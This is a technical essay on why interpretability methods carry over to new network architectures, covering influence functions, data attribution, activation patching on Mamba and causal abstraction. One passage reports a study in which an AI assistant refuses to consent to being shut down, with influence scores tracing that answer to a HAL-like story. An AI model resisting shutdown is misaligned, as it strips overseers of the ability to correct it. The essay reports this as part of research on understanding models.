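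Koh and Liang used the method to trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing from the training data 20 children who had not returned. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But for a randomly chosen misclassified child, those four training examples were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

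### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that H is invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies all three, but deep networks usually don't. For deep networks, Koh and Liang made H invertible by adding a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step known as damping. They tested the resulting estimates on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the effect of removing each image and training further.

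Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, made the same comparison on larger networks. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the examples in the right order. On MNIST digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.87 for the small convolutional network to 0.51 for LeNet and 0.22 for ResNet50. Deeper networks had more sharply curved losses, which may explain part of the decline, because a linear approximation to the gradient is then accurate over a shorter distance.

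The results also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. On a tiny network where Basu and colleagues could compute H exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. But on CIFAR-10 images, the correlation for ResNet18 was higher without weight decay (0.69 against 0.42), so there is no simple rule for when to trust the estimates.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training pictures, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test pictures they tried. The standard of comparison was also doubtful here, because training the network for two more epochs on all the data changed the loss on one of those pictures by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single training picture. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the reason for the fragility unclear,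 and re-examined how researchers validate the method.

Influence functions ran on all of these networks, so they were portable even where they were inaccurate.

### What the formula estimates instead

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argues that retraining was the wrong standard. Suppose that, in the regression with 300 points, training stopped early, at a slope of 1.9 instead of 2. Removing one copy of (2, 5) should lower the slope. But removing it and training to the end raises the slope by 0.098, to 1.998, because nearly all the change comes from finishing the training. The influence formula gives −0.0027 at a slope of 1.9, which is close to the effect of removing the point alone.

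Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three arise because retraining from new random weights can lead to a different minimum, damping keeps the estimate close to the old parameters, and the original training may have stopped early. The other two are errors from the linear approximation and from solving for $H^{-1}$ only approximately. The first three were larger than the other two in every kind of neural network they tested, including a two-layer transformer, where early stopping contributed most.

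They then defined a quantity that leaves out the first three parts, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ are the parameters where training stopped and $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the network's output for example i, the PBRF for removing z is

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) - \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

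The term $D_i$ measures how far the new output is from the old one. For the squared loss in the example, it is half the squared difference. The PBRF describes how the network would change if it had to get worse at z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

The table gives rank correlations between influence estimates and three ways of measuring the effect of removing a digit from MNIST.

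| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual figures are imprecise, with 20 removals per network, but the last column is the highest for every network, and by a wide margin for all except LeNet.

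This defence of influence functions is limited because Bae and colleagues derived the PBRF from what the algorithm computes. A high correlation therefore shows that the algorithm computes the PBRF well, but not that the PBRF is worth knowing. It can help find mislabelled examples, but it is less useful for working out whether a model would still give dangerous advice if it had never seen certain documents.

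This episode is evidence against the simple form of the statistical explanation. Researchers learned that the original theory did not apply, but they kept the calculation and found a new justification for it. Similarly, the integrated gradients formula stayed in use while later researchers corrected the theorems about it.

### Large language models and the form of a layer

Influence functions still required too much computation for large models. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the largest network anyone had applied them to before 2023 was a vision transformer with 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation that depends on the form of particular layers.

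They first replaced H with G + λI, where G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative, so the sum is always invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the same replacement to weight the examples behind a steering vector. G is as large as H, however. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks it by using a property of linear layers. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, the gradient for those weights is the product of two vectors, a and the gradient at the layer's output. K-FAC treats the layers as independent of each other and approximates the part of G that belongs to layer ℓ as

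$$G_\ell \approx A_{\ell-1} \otimes S_\ell,$$

where A contains average products of the layer's inputs with one another, S contains the same for its output gradients, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $G_\ell$ has a trillion entries, while A and S have two million between them.

K-FAC was originally defined for feedforward networks, where each weight acts once per input. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position in an image, and recurrent networks reuse them at every step, so the gradient becomes a sum of many products. To extend K-FAC to these networks, researchers added new probabilistic assumptions, for convolutional networks in 2016 and for recurrent ones in 2018. Transformers reuse their weights at every token, and Grosse and colleagues were not sure that either set of assumptions suited transformers.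 They used a variant called EK-FAC, which corrects the scale of the approximation with exact gradients summed over tokens.

They also covered only the feedforward (MLP) layers and treated the attention, embedding and normalisation parameters as fixed, although the influence function formula itself does not refer to any particular layer. The MLP layers contain most of a transformer's parameters, but the scores probably miss some influence that passes through the others.

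In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its subject. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top 20 were related to the query in theme, and the most influential was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The researchers validated their estimates against the PBRF rather than by retraining, and they could search only a fraction of the training data. The contrast is suggestive, but it does not prove that removing the Hal scene would have changed the assistant's answer.

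### Training-data attribution in 2025 and 2026

Influence functions are now one family of methods for training-data attribution, which estimates how training examples contribute to a model's behaviour. A simpler family compares gradients directly, without using $H^{-1}$. It gives a training example a high score if a small training step on that example would also reduce the loss on the query.

Model size is no longer the main obstacle to gradient-based attribution. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several attribution methods on models with 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs. The software can store a linear layer's gradient as its two factors, and related forms exist for convolutional and embedding layers. For a layer with no such form, it can compute the full gradient and compress it with a random projection. The layer type therefore affects the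 resources gradient-based attribution needs more than whether it can run at all, which fits the weaker version of the access explanation.

Researchers still dispute how accurate these methods are. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data in language models. Few researchers can check this themselves, because retraining takes so much compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for validation. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues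 (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call the task "a fundamental open problem".

A recent method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), comes close to the original statistical aim. It calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through every step of training. When random 1% subsets of the training data were removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier methods reached 0.25. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, trained on instruction data, where earlier methods did no better than guessing.

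MAGIC requires the analyst to control the training run by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, and possibly by modifying the training procedure so that small changes in the data's weights have smooth effects. This is far more access than Koh and Liang needed, but none of it depends on a particular kind of layer, and MAGIC worked on both a convolutional network and a transformer. A method's portability evidently depends less on how much access it needs than on whether it requires a part that some networks lack.

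Theoretical soundness has not determined which attribution methods people adopt. According to *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that choices with no theoretical justification clearly outperformed earlier methods on image diffusion models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the field should judge its methods by how useful they are for pretraining decisions, a practical standard rather than a statistical one.

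### Measuring the similarity of two networks

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Hotelling published in 1936, compares two sets of measurements on the same objects. It finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums in the same way. To compare two networks, an analyst gives them the same pictures and uses the activations of one layer from each network as the two sets.

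CCA breaks down in wide layers. If each layer has at least as many units as there are pictures, CCA will generally find perfect correlations even between unrelated networks, because there are enough weights to fit anything. Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks in 2019, partly for this reason. If X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per picture and each column's average subtracted, the linear version is

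$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With one unit in each layer, this is the ordinary squared correlation.

CCA and CKA both need only activations, and both have roots in statistics, so their use on any pair of architectures supports the access and statistical explanations equally. The shift from CCA to CKA is a little more informative. CCA's failure in wide layers can explain the shift, but access cannot, because the two measures have the same access requirements. Statistics may therefore help to explain which of several equally portable methods researchers prefer.

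### Information criteria and parameters that data cannot fix

Information criteria show that sound statistics and low access are not enough together. They score a fitted model by how well it explains the training data, with a penalty for its number of parameters. Akaike's criterion (AIC) and Schwarz's (BIC), both from the 1970s, are

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln\hat{L}, \qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln\hat{L},$$

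where k is the number of parameters, n the number of examples and $\hat{L}$ the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower is better. Anyone who can query a model on its training data and count its parameters can compute both.

Suppose a network with a million parameters classifies 50,000 training pictures into ten classes perfectly and with full confidence. Its AIC is 2 million and its BIC is about 10.8 million. A model with no parameters that gives every class a probability of 10% scores about 230,000 on both. The criteria therefore rank guessing above the network, even if the network does well on new pictures.

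The theory behind the penalties assumes that parameters are identifiable, meaning that different parameter values give different models. Neural networks violate this assumption. For instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output, so it makes no sense to count them as full parameters. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces k/2 in the BIC penalty with a number that can be much smaller for such models, but that number is difficult to compute for a large network. Engineers usually measure accuracy on held-out data instead.

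The same kind of redundancy makes H singular in influence functions, yet influence functions remained in use for deep networks, while the classical information criteria never became standard. A damped influence formula still ranks examples usefully, but a penalty based on the wrong parameter count can reverse the choice between models. The comparison is imperfect because information criteria choose between models rather than explain one, and because held-out data was an easy substitute for them.

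### Occlusion, with little theory behind it

Occlusion requires minimal access to the network and has hardly any statistical theory behind it. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across their pictures, but no statistical principle determines the square's size or colour, although both can change the result.

The scores can also be wrong in simple cases. Suppose a picture contains two dogs and the network outputs "dog" with the same confidence whether one or both are visible. Covering either dog alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, average each dog's effect over the orders in which the dogs could be uncovered, which gives each dog half the credit.

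Occlusion has no statistical guarantee, but it carried over to new architectures. The same procedure works on a vision transformer, and it works on a language model with deleted words in place of grey squares. In 2026 Jia and colleagues used masking both to produce heatmaps, with RISE, and to score them. The logit lens also spread without a statistical guarantee. Occlusion is easy to understand and program, which may have helped it spread. Its survival is evidence against the statistical explanation, but it doesn't decide between access and causal theory, because occlusion also has a causal interpretation in which the analyst changes the input and observes what happens.

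Statistics explains why a method's output keeps its meaning on a new network, but not why the method carries over. If a probe reaches 90% accuracy on held-out examples, that figure estimates its accuracy on further examples of the same kind, whether the activations come from an LSTM or from Mamba. The estimate requires the held-out examples to be a fair sample, which doesn't depend on the architecture. An influence score, however, keeps its original meaning only where the assumptions about the loss hold, as they do for a regularised logistic regression. On a ResNet, the same formula still returns a number, but that number is often a wrong estimate of the effect of retraining without a given example.

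## Activation patching and the explanation from causal theory

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. It is a good test of the explanation from causal theory because its results have an exact meaning in that theory. Causal theory requires only that an experimenter can set one part of a system and observe the effect, which takes a few lines of code in any network. Influence functions, by contrast, depend on assumptions about the loss that don't hold for deep networks.

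### Direct and indirect effects

Judea Pearl formalised direct and indirect effects in 2001, building on work by Robins and Greenland. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains the distinction with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease the drug treats. The drug thus has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator.

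Let x stand for treatment, x\* for no treatment, Y for the outcome, and $Z_x$ for the aspirin a patient would take if treated. In the notation of *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), which restates Pearl's definitions, the natural direct and indirect effects are

$$
\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, Z_{x^*}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x^*], \qquad
\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x^*, Z_x] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x^*].
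$$

Suppose 40% of untreated patients recover, and 45% would recover if they stayed untreated but took as much aspirin as treated patients do. The indirect effect is then 5 percentage points. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) retells another of Pearl's examples, in which a policy maker wants to predict the gender mix of a workforce if employers could not ask applicants their gender. The prediction requires switching off the direct path from gender to hiring and leaving the indirect paths on.

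Researchers cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so they have to estimate the effect of treatment from groups. Vig and colleagues point out that this problem does not arise with a language model, because an experimenter can run the model on the same sentence under any intervention.

They treated single neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as mediators of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1, so the total effect of the change was more than ninetyfold. To measure the part that passes through a neuron z, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it had for "man":

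$$
\text{IE}(z) = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z = z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1,
$$

where y is the ratio of the two probabilities. If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5.

Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried much of the effect. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because this need not happen in a nonlinear network. The findings held for GPT-2 and two other models that generate text from left to right, and less clearly for three that fill in masked words. All six were transformers, so the study could not show whether the approach would work on other architectures, although Vig and colleagues expected much of it to.

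### Patching step by step

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching to find where a model recalls a fact. The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "Michael Jordan professionally played", and save its activations. Record the probability p of the correct answer, "basketball".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "Pelé professionally played", and record the new probability p\* of "basketball".
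3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, at one layer and one token, with its saved value from the clean run. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and record the probability $p_{\text{patched}}$.

The indirect effect of that activation is

$$
\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p^*}{p - p^*}.
$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 on the clean prompt, 0.1 on the corrupted one and 0.6 after patching, the patch recovers (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 71%, of the probability lost to corruption. The numerator is Pearl's natural indirect effect for a single prompt, because the input stays corrupted while the mediator, the patched activation, takes the value it would have had with the clean input. The denominator is the total effect.

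The original causal tracing experiments on GPT models corrupted the prompt's subject with random noise. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced it with another subject, so that both prompts were ordinary text and the patched values came from states the model normally enters.

An experimenter can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the normal answer depends on an activation, whereas the first direction tests whether the activation is enough to bring the answer back. The results can disagree, for example when two components carry the same information. Restoring either one may bring back the answer, while removing either one may change nothing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) cites cases in which other attention heads compensated for a head that researchers had removed. A small effect from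 removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part in producing the answer.

### Facts in Mamba

Sharma and colleagues patched Mamba-2.8b and a transformer of the same size, Pythia-2.8b, on 400 facts of six types, such as a country's capital or an athlete's sport. They began with the residual stream, which both models have. In Mamba, patching had large effects at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier work on GPT models had found the same pattern.

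The next step was to patch parts of a layer, which differ between the two models. In the transformer, attention outputs matter mainly at the late place and MLP outputs at the early one. A Mamba block has neither attention nor an MLP, so Sharma and colleagues patched three other values: the output of the convolution and state-space step, the gate, and the output of the whole block. The state-space output behaved like attention, with large effects only at the late place. None of the three behaved like an MLP. The gate's effects were larger at the early place, but they were very weak.

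They then restored the residual stream at the last subject token while holding one part of every block at its corrupted values. Holding the block's output at those values weakened the effect of the restoration most. This is partly because it also cuts off the gate and the state-space output. When they subtracted the effects of those two, a strong effect remained in the early and middle layers, so the projection matrix that produces the block's output probably does matter there.

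They also tried ROME, the editing technique. It treats a weight matrix W as a store of associations, in which a vector $k_*$ for the subject retrieves a vector $v_*$ for the fact. To make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", ROME finds a $v_*$ that produces this answer and adds a matrix Δ such that

$$
(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*.
$$

Δ has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector, so it changes the output along only one direction. A good edit should still work when the prompt is reworded and should leave other facts unchanged, including who leads the United States.

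In transformers, W is a particular matrix in the MLP. Mamba had three candidates, and Sharma and colleagues tried each one at every layer on 2,000 invented facts. The patching results suggested editing the gate's matrix, since the gate's effects were concentrated on the last subject token, as an MLP's are. Editing it often worked but failed abruptly at some middle layers. Editing the output projection gave the best results overall. The forum commenter who expected causal tracing and rank-one editing to outlast the transformer was right about Mamba, but researchers still had to find the right matrix by experiment.

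Attention knock-out carried over least well. In a transformer, setting one attention score to minus infinity stops information from passing from one token to another through that head. Mamba's hidden attention matrices suggest an equivalent, subtracting one token's contribution from another token's state. Sharma and colleagues tried this, but the model could often still use information from the blocked token. Mamba's convolution mixes each token into the three that follow, and a nonlinear function then makes it hard to calculate how much to subtract.

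They used a cruder block instead, which replaces a token's input to the convolution with an average value and so hides it from all later tokens. Hiding the words outside the subject in the early-middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. But they could not isolate what the last token receives directly, which earlier researchers had done in GPT models.

### A circuit without attention heads

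In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right. Kevin Wang's team traced its answers to a circuit that includes name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated one. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) adds that the circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name.

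Mamba has no attention heads to fill these roles. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the parts of a 370-million-parameter Mamba model that perform the same task. The model is right on about 96% of their prompts. Most of the prompts name three people and then repeat two of the names as the givers of a present, so the remaining name is the correct answer. They corrupted a prompt by changing a name so that the correct answer changed.

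They patched corrupted values into the input of each layer at each token. Of the 48 layers, numbered from 0, layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. They next asked which layers move information between tokens. In a transformer this happens in the attention heads, but in Mamba it happens in the convolution and the recurrent state. They used corrupted inputs to block both in every layer, then unblocked one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 belonged to every set of unblocked layers they found, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them. Layer 0 therefore matters mainly for what it does to each token separately.

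Patching the convolution in layer 39 showed that it shifts each name one token forward before the name enters the state, similar to the delay Wang and colleagues found in a smaller Mamba model. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then averaged the activations for each name at that shifted position. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model's answer changed to the intended name more than 95% of the time. This worked well between the first three name positions but much less well between those and the last two, where names are repeated.

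They also looked for the connections the task needs. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an experimenter can corrupt the connection from layer i to layer j alone by changing the input of layer j:

$$
\text{input}_j \leftarrow \text{input}_j - \text{output}_i + \text{output}_i^{\text{corrupted}}.
$$

Patching the connections between layers requires a residual stream but no attention heads. The model's 48 layers, input and output have 1,225 possible connections, so these were ranked with a gradient approximation instead of being patched one by one. After further pruning by patching, the remaining graph was right on 88% of new examples. The circuit is incomplete because it doesn't explain what the layers before layer 39 do to the names or how later layers decode the answer.

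| Analysis | Kept in Mamba | Chosen anew for Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the residual stream | The three runs and the indirect effect | Nothing |
| Patching parts of a layer | The same | Convolution, state, gate and block output, in place of heads and MLPs |
| Editing facts with ROME | The rank-one update | Which of three matrices to edit |
| Attention knock-out | The aim of blocking information between tokens | A coarser block that hides a token from all later ones |

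The intervention itself transferred directly. For every analysis below the level of the residual stream, the researchers had to decide again where to intervene.

### The choice of mediator

The weak point of the causal explanation is that causal theory defines the effect of changing a node in a graph, but the analyst decides what the nodes are. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, a node can be a whole layer, a neuron, an attention head, a group of neurons or a direction in activation space, and the best choice depends on the purpose of the study.

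The choice of what to patch can change the result. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever the sum of two neurons exceeds 1.5. Both neurons are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either neuron alone gives a sum of 1, which doesn't restore the right answer, so each has an indirect effect of zero, but patching both restores it. An analyst who tests neurons one by one would conclude that neither matters, despite applying the formula correctly. In practice, the analyst can't test every group, because a layer of n neurons has 2<sup>n</sup> groups, or every direction, because there are infinitely many.

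Mueller and colleagues note that many kinds of mediator generalise to architectures other than the transformer, and name attention heads as the main exception. The same formula defines the indirect effect of a head and of a layer, but a new network may have layers and no attention heads. The access explanation relies on this difference.

### Causal abstraction

Some researchers want to show not only which parts of a network an effect passes through but also that the network carries out a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern defined for causal models in general and Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, provides a standard for such claims. By this standard, an algorithm describes a network if intervening on a step of the algorithm has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding part of the network.

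In one of Geiger's test tasks, the network must decide whether $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, which is true when both pairs match or neither does. A plausible algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. On the base input (a, a, b, c), the left equality is true and the right one is false, so the answer is "no". On a second input, (d, e, f, f), the left equality is false. If we copy that value into the algorithm's run on the base input, both equalities are false and the answer becomes "yes". If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should also switch to "yes" when the experimenter copies the part of its activation that is supposed to hold the left equality from the second run into the base run.

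To find that part, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search. It transforms a layer's activation h with an invertible map φ, replaces some coordinates of φ(h) with those from the other input, and applies φ<sup>−1</sup> to return to an ordinary activation. Training adjusts φ until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test cases in which the answers match. In the original method φ is linear, essentially a rotation.

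*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) asks what happens if φ can be any invertible function. It proves that, under a few conditions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that each layer gives different inputs different activations and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly speaking, φ can then work as a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from the activations, computes what the algorithm would answer, and supplies an activation that makes the network give that answer.

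The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but the experiments also included randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing. One experiment matched Pythia models to an algorithm for indirect object identification that checks the order of the names. With a nonlinear φ, accuracy was 100% even for randomly initialised models. On the equality task, a random network reached more than 80%. With a linear φ, the equalities were harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which looked like a fact about the network, but the difference disappeared when φ was nonlinear.

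There are two replies, both based on results in the same paper. The first is to require that φ work on new inputs. The learned map failed on test sentences containing names absent from training, as a lookup table would. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that limited data is enough to learn one that generalises. The second reply is to keep φ linear. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot formally justify restricting φ to linear maps. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

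The requirement of new names seems the better reply because, unlike the linear restriction, it does not depend on a guess about how networks store information. A future architecture might not fit that guess. Alignment search would still run on such a network and return a score, because it only needs to read and change activations. A patching result of 0.71 would still mean that one replacement recovers 71% of the difference. But the claim that the network follows a certain algorithm would need support from outside causal theory.

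### Separating theory from access

Since patching requires only reading and changing activations, its success on Mamba fits both the access explanation and the causal one. Ablation helps separate them because researchers used it before they described it in causal terms. According to the history by Mueller and colleagues, researchers were already pruning networks in 1988 to make them readable, and between 2017 and 2019 others forced neurons on or off in word embeddings, image generators and translation models. Mediation analysis became popular in this field only after Vig and colleagues' 2020 study. Lakretz and colleagues had already used ablation to find the LSTM's number units, and researchers later applied the same operation to transformers.

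A defender of the causal explanation can correctly answer that ablation is an intervention whether or not the experimenter knows Pearl's work. But if causal theory explains portability only because an experimenter can set a part of any network to a chosen value, this explanation is hard to distinguish from the one based on access.

Theory may have influenced which version of ablation people prefer. Zero is often not a value an activation would take on any real input, so setting it to zero does not generally measure a natural indirect effect. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso mention that zeros and averages can put a network into unusual states, and describe using values from another prompt as a common alternative. Zero ablation has stayed in use despite its weaker theoretical basis. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso themselves used it to remove whole layers, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues used it on transformer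 units in 2025.

Causal analyses of attention heads are the opposite case, because they rest on the same theory but require more access. The comparison by Sharma and colleagues is especially useful because the same researchers studied factual recall in the same model throughout. Residual stream patching worked on Mamba without modification, but attention knock-out, which they also class as causal mediation analysis, had no exact equivalent. Since both methods share a theory, it cannot explain this difference, but their access requirements can. This is one study of one architecture, though, and the theory may still have helped by giving the researchers a reason to build a substitute for knock-out within months of Mamba's release.

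The causal explanation also predicts that methods that change activations will carry over better than methods that only read them, but on Mamba they did not. Probes, the tuned lens, and sparse autoencoders, which Mueller and colleagues describe as correlational, worked there without new definitions, just as steering vectors did. A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence of what a network uses to produce its answer than a patching result is, but researchers still applied probes to new architectures.

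## Selection, similar designs and software as explanations

On Mamba, access requirements predicted better than causal theory did which causal analyses would work unchanged. But the same record could have other causes. Authors may have defined portability in a way that always includes low-access methods, and historians may remember only the methods that lasted. Methods may also have carried over because the newer networks resemble the older ones, or shared software may have made a few methods so easy to run that researchers kept using them.

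### Portability by definition

If "portable" means "does not look inside the network", low-access methods are portable by definition, and no historical evidence could show otherwise. Molnar and El Mekkaoui and colleagues come close to defining it this way. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) do too in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. They call a method generalizable if it only queries the model, and conclude that such a method can explain any kind of model.

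The claim is testable if it concerns what researchers did with a method instead of what the method can do. For methods published before a given architecture existed, the access explanation predicts that researchers will later apply a larger share of those that need only queries, gradients or activations to that architecture than of those defined in terms of a specific component. This prediction could be false, since some methods that need little access, such as Trepan, never became standard tools. A test also has to count methods that researchers rebuilt for the new architecture, because otherwise the result is trivial when the architecture lacks the component.

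The coder also has to assign access levels before knowing which methods lasted, because many cases are debatable. RxREN, a rule extractor from 2012, removes the input units that matter little and then finds the range of each remaining input that goes with each class. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class it as pedagogical, while Guidotti and colleagues do not mark it as generalizable. Removing an input unit modifies the network, but in an ordinary feedforward network it has the same effect as setting that input to zero, which an analyst can do through queries. The surveys also disagree about Sensitivity Analysis. Schwalbe and Finzel class it as model-specific, while Guidotti and colleagues class it as model-agnostic because they describe it as a procedure, based on Gaussian process classification, that can explain any classifier. A coder who already knew which methods had spread could unknowingly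 settle such cases in favour of a preferred theory.

### Methods that few people remember

The methods still in use cannot by themselves show whether low access requirements helped methods survive. Suppose researchers had published 200 low-access methods and 50 structure-tied ones, and 10 of the first kind and 5 of the second were still in use. Low-access methods would make up two-thirds of the survivors, but their survival rate would be 5%, compared with 10% for structure-tied methods. The access explanation predicts that low-access methods would have the higher rate.

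The review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, which covers 81 rule-extraction methods from 89 papers, gives an idea of how many methods are left out of a history that includes only the survivors. Its low-access methods include ANN-DT, which fits a decision tree to the network's outputs; BIO-RE, which fits Boolean functions to them; and G-REX, which uses genetic programming to evolve rules that imitate the network. G-REX's inventors later applied it to ensembles of decision trees, so it did carry over in practice. The structure-tied methods include GLARE, which ranks inputs by the size of the network's weights, and BRAINNE, whose first version worked only on networks with no hidden layer. Few people who study language models today would recognise these names. The review does not track how often each method was used later, so it can't show whether low-access or structure-tied methods disappeared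 faster.

The survey by Guidotti and colleagues is a better starting point for a count. They compiled it just before transformers became the standard design for language, so a method did not need to succeed on transformers to be included. Its main table lists 54 methods. Twelve build a readable model from scratch and 11 explain tree ensembles or support vector machines, which leaves 31 that explain neural networks or any model.

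However, the survey's own mark for generalizable methods would be a poor measure of access requirements. None of the methods made specifically for deep networks has the mark, and most of the methods that have it explain models of tabular data. Comparing marked and unmarked methods would therefore mostly compare methods for tables with methods for images and text. The mark also puts integrated gradients and Grad-CAM in the same class, although only Grad-CAM needs a spatial feature map. The survey's list can serve as a sample if someone codes each method's access requirements from the original papers.

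Even a list that was complete in 2018 might omit a method that disappeared in 1998. El Mekkaoui and colleagues set no limit on publication year and followed up older surveys, so they probably found more of the early failures. But they included only papers with clear descriptions and experiments, and the unclear papers they excluded may be the ones that other researchers ignored.

### Networks without ordinary gradients

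Convolutional networks, LSTMs, transformers and Mamba all compute with vectors of real numbers, and engineers train them all with gradients. Most of the recent designs have residual connections, and language models of every design still produce tokens. Someone who favours similarity as the explanation can argue that gradient methods spread because every successful design kept gradients available. On this view, "low access" only means needing what all these networks happened to share. The tuned lens fits this argument well because it depends on a residual block, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers.

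Spiking neural networks are less similar. Their units communicate by all-or-nothing pulses, which special chips can process with little energy. A common kind of unit adds its input to a stored potential that leaks away over time, and emits a spike when the potential reaches a threshold:

$$v_t = 0.5\,v_{t-1} + I_t, \qquad s_t = 1 \text{ if } v_t \ge 1, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

After a spike, the unit subtracts the threshold of 1 from its potential $v$. With a constant input of 0.7, $v$ goes to 0.7 and then to 1.05, so the unit fires at the second step. Over four steps its output is 0, 1, 0, 1. An input of 0.71 gives the same output, so the gradient is zero, as it is for almost every input.

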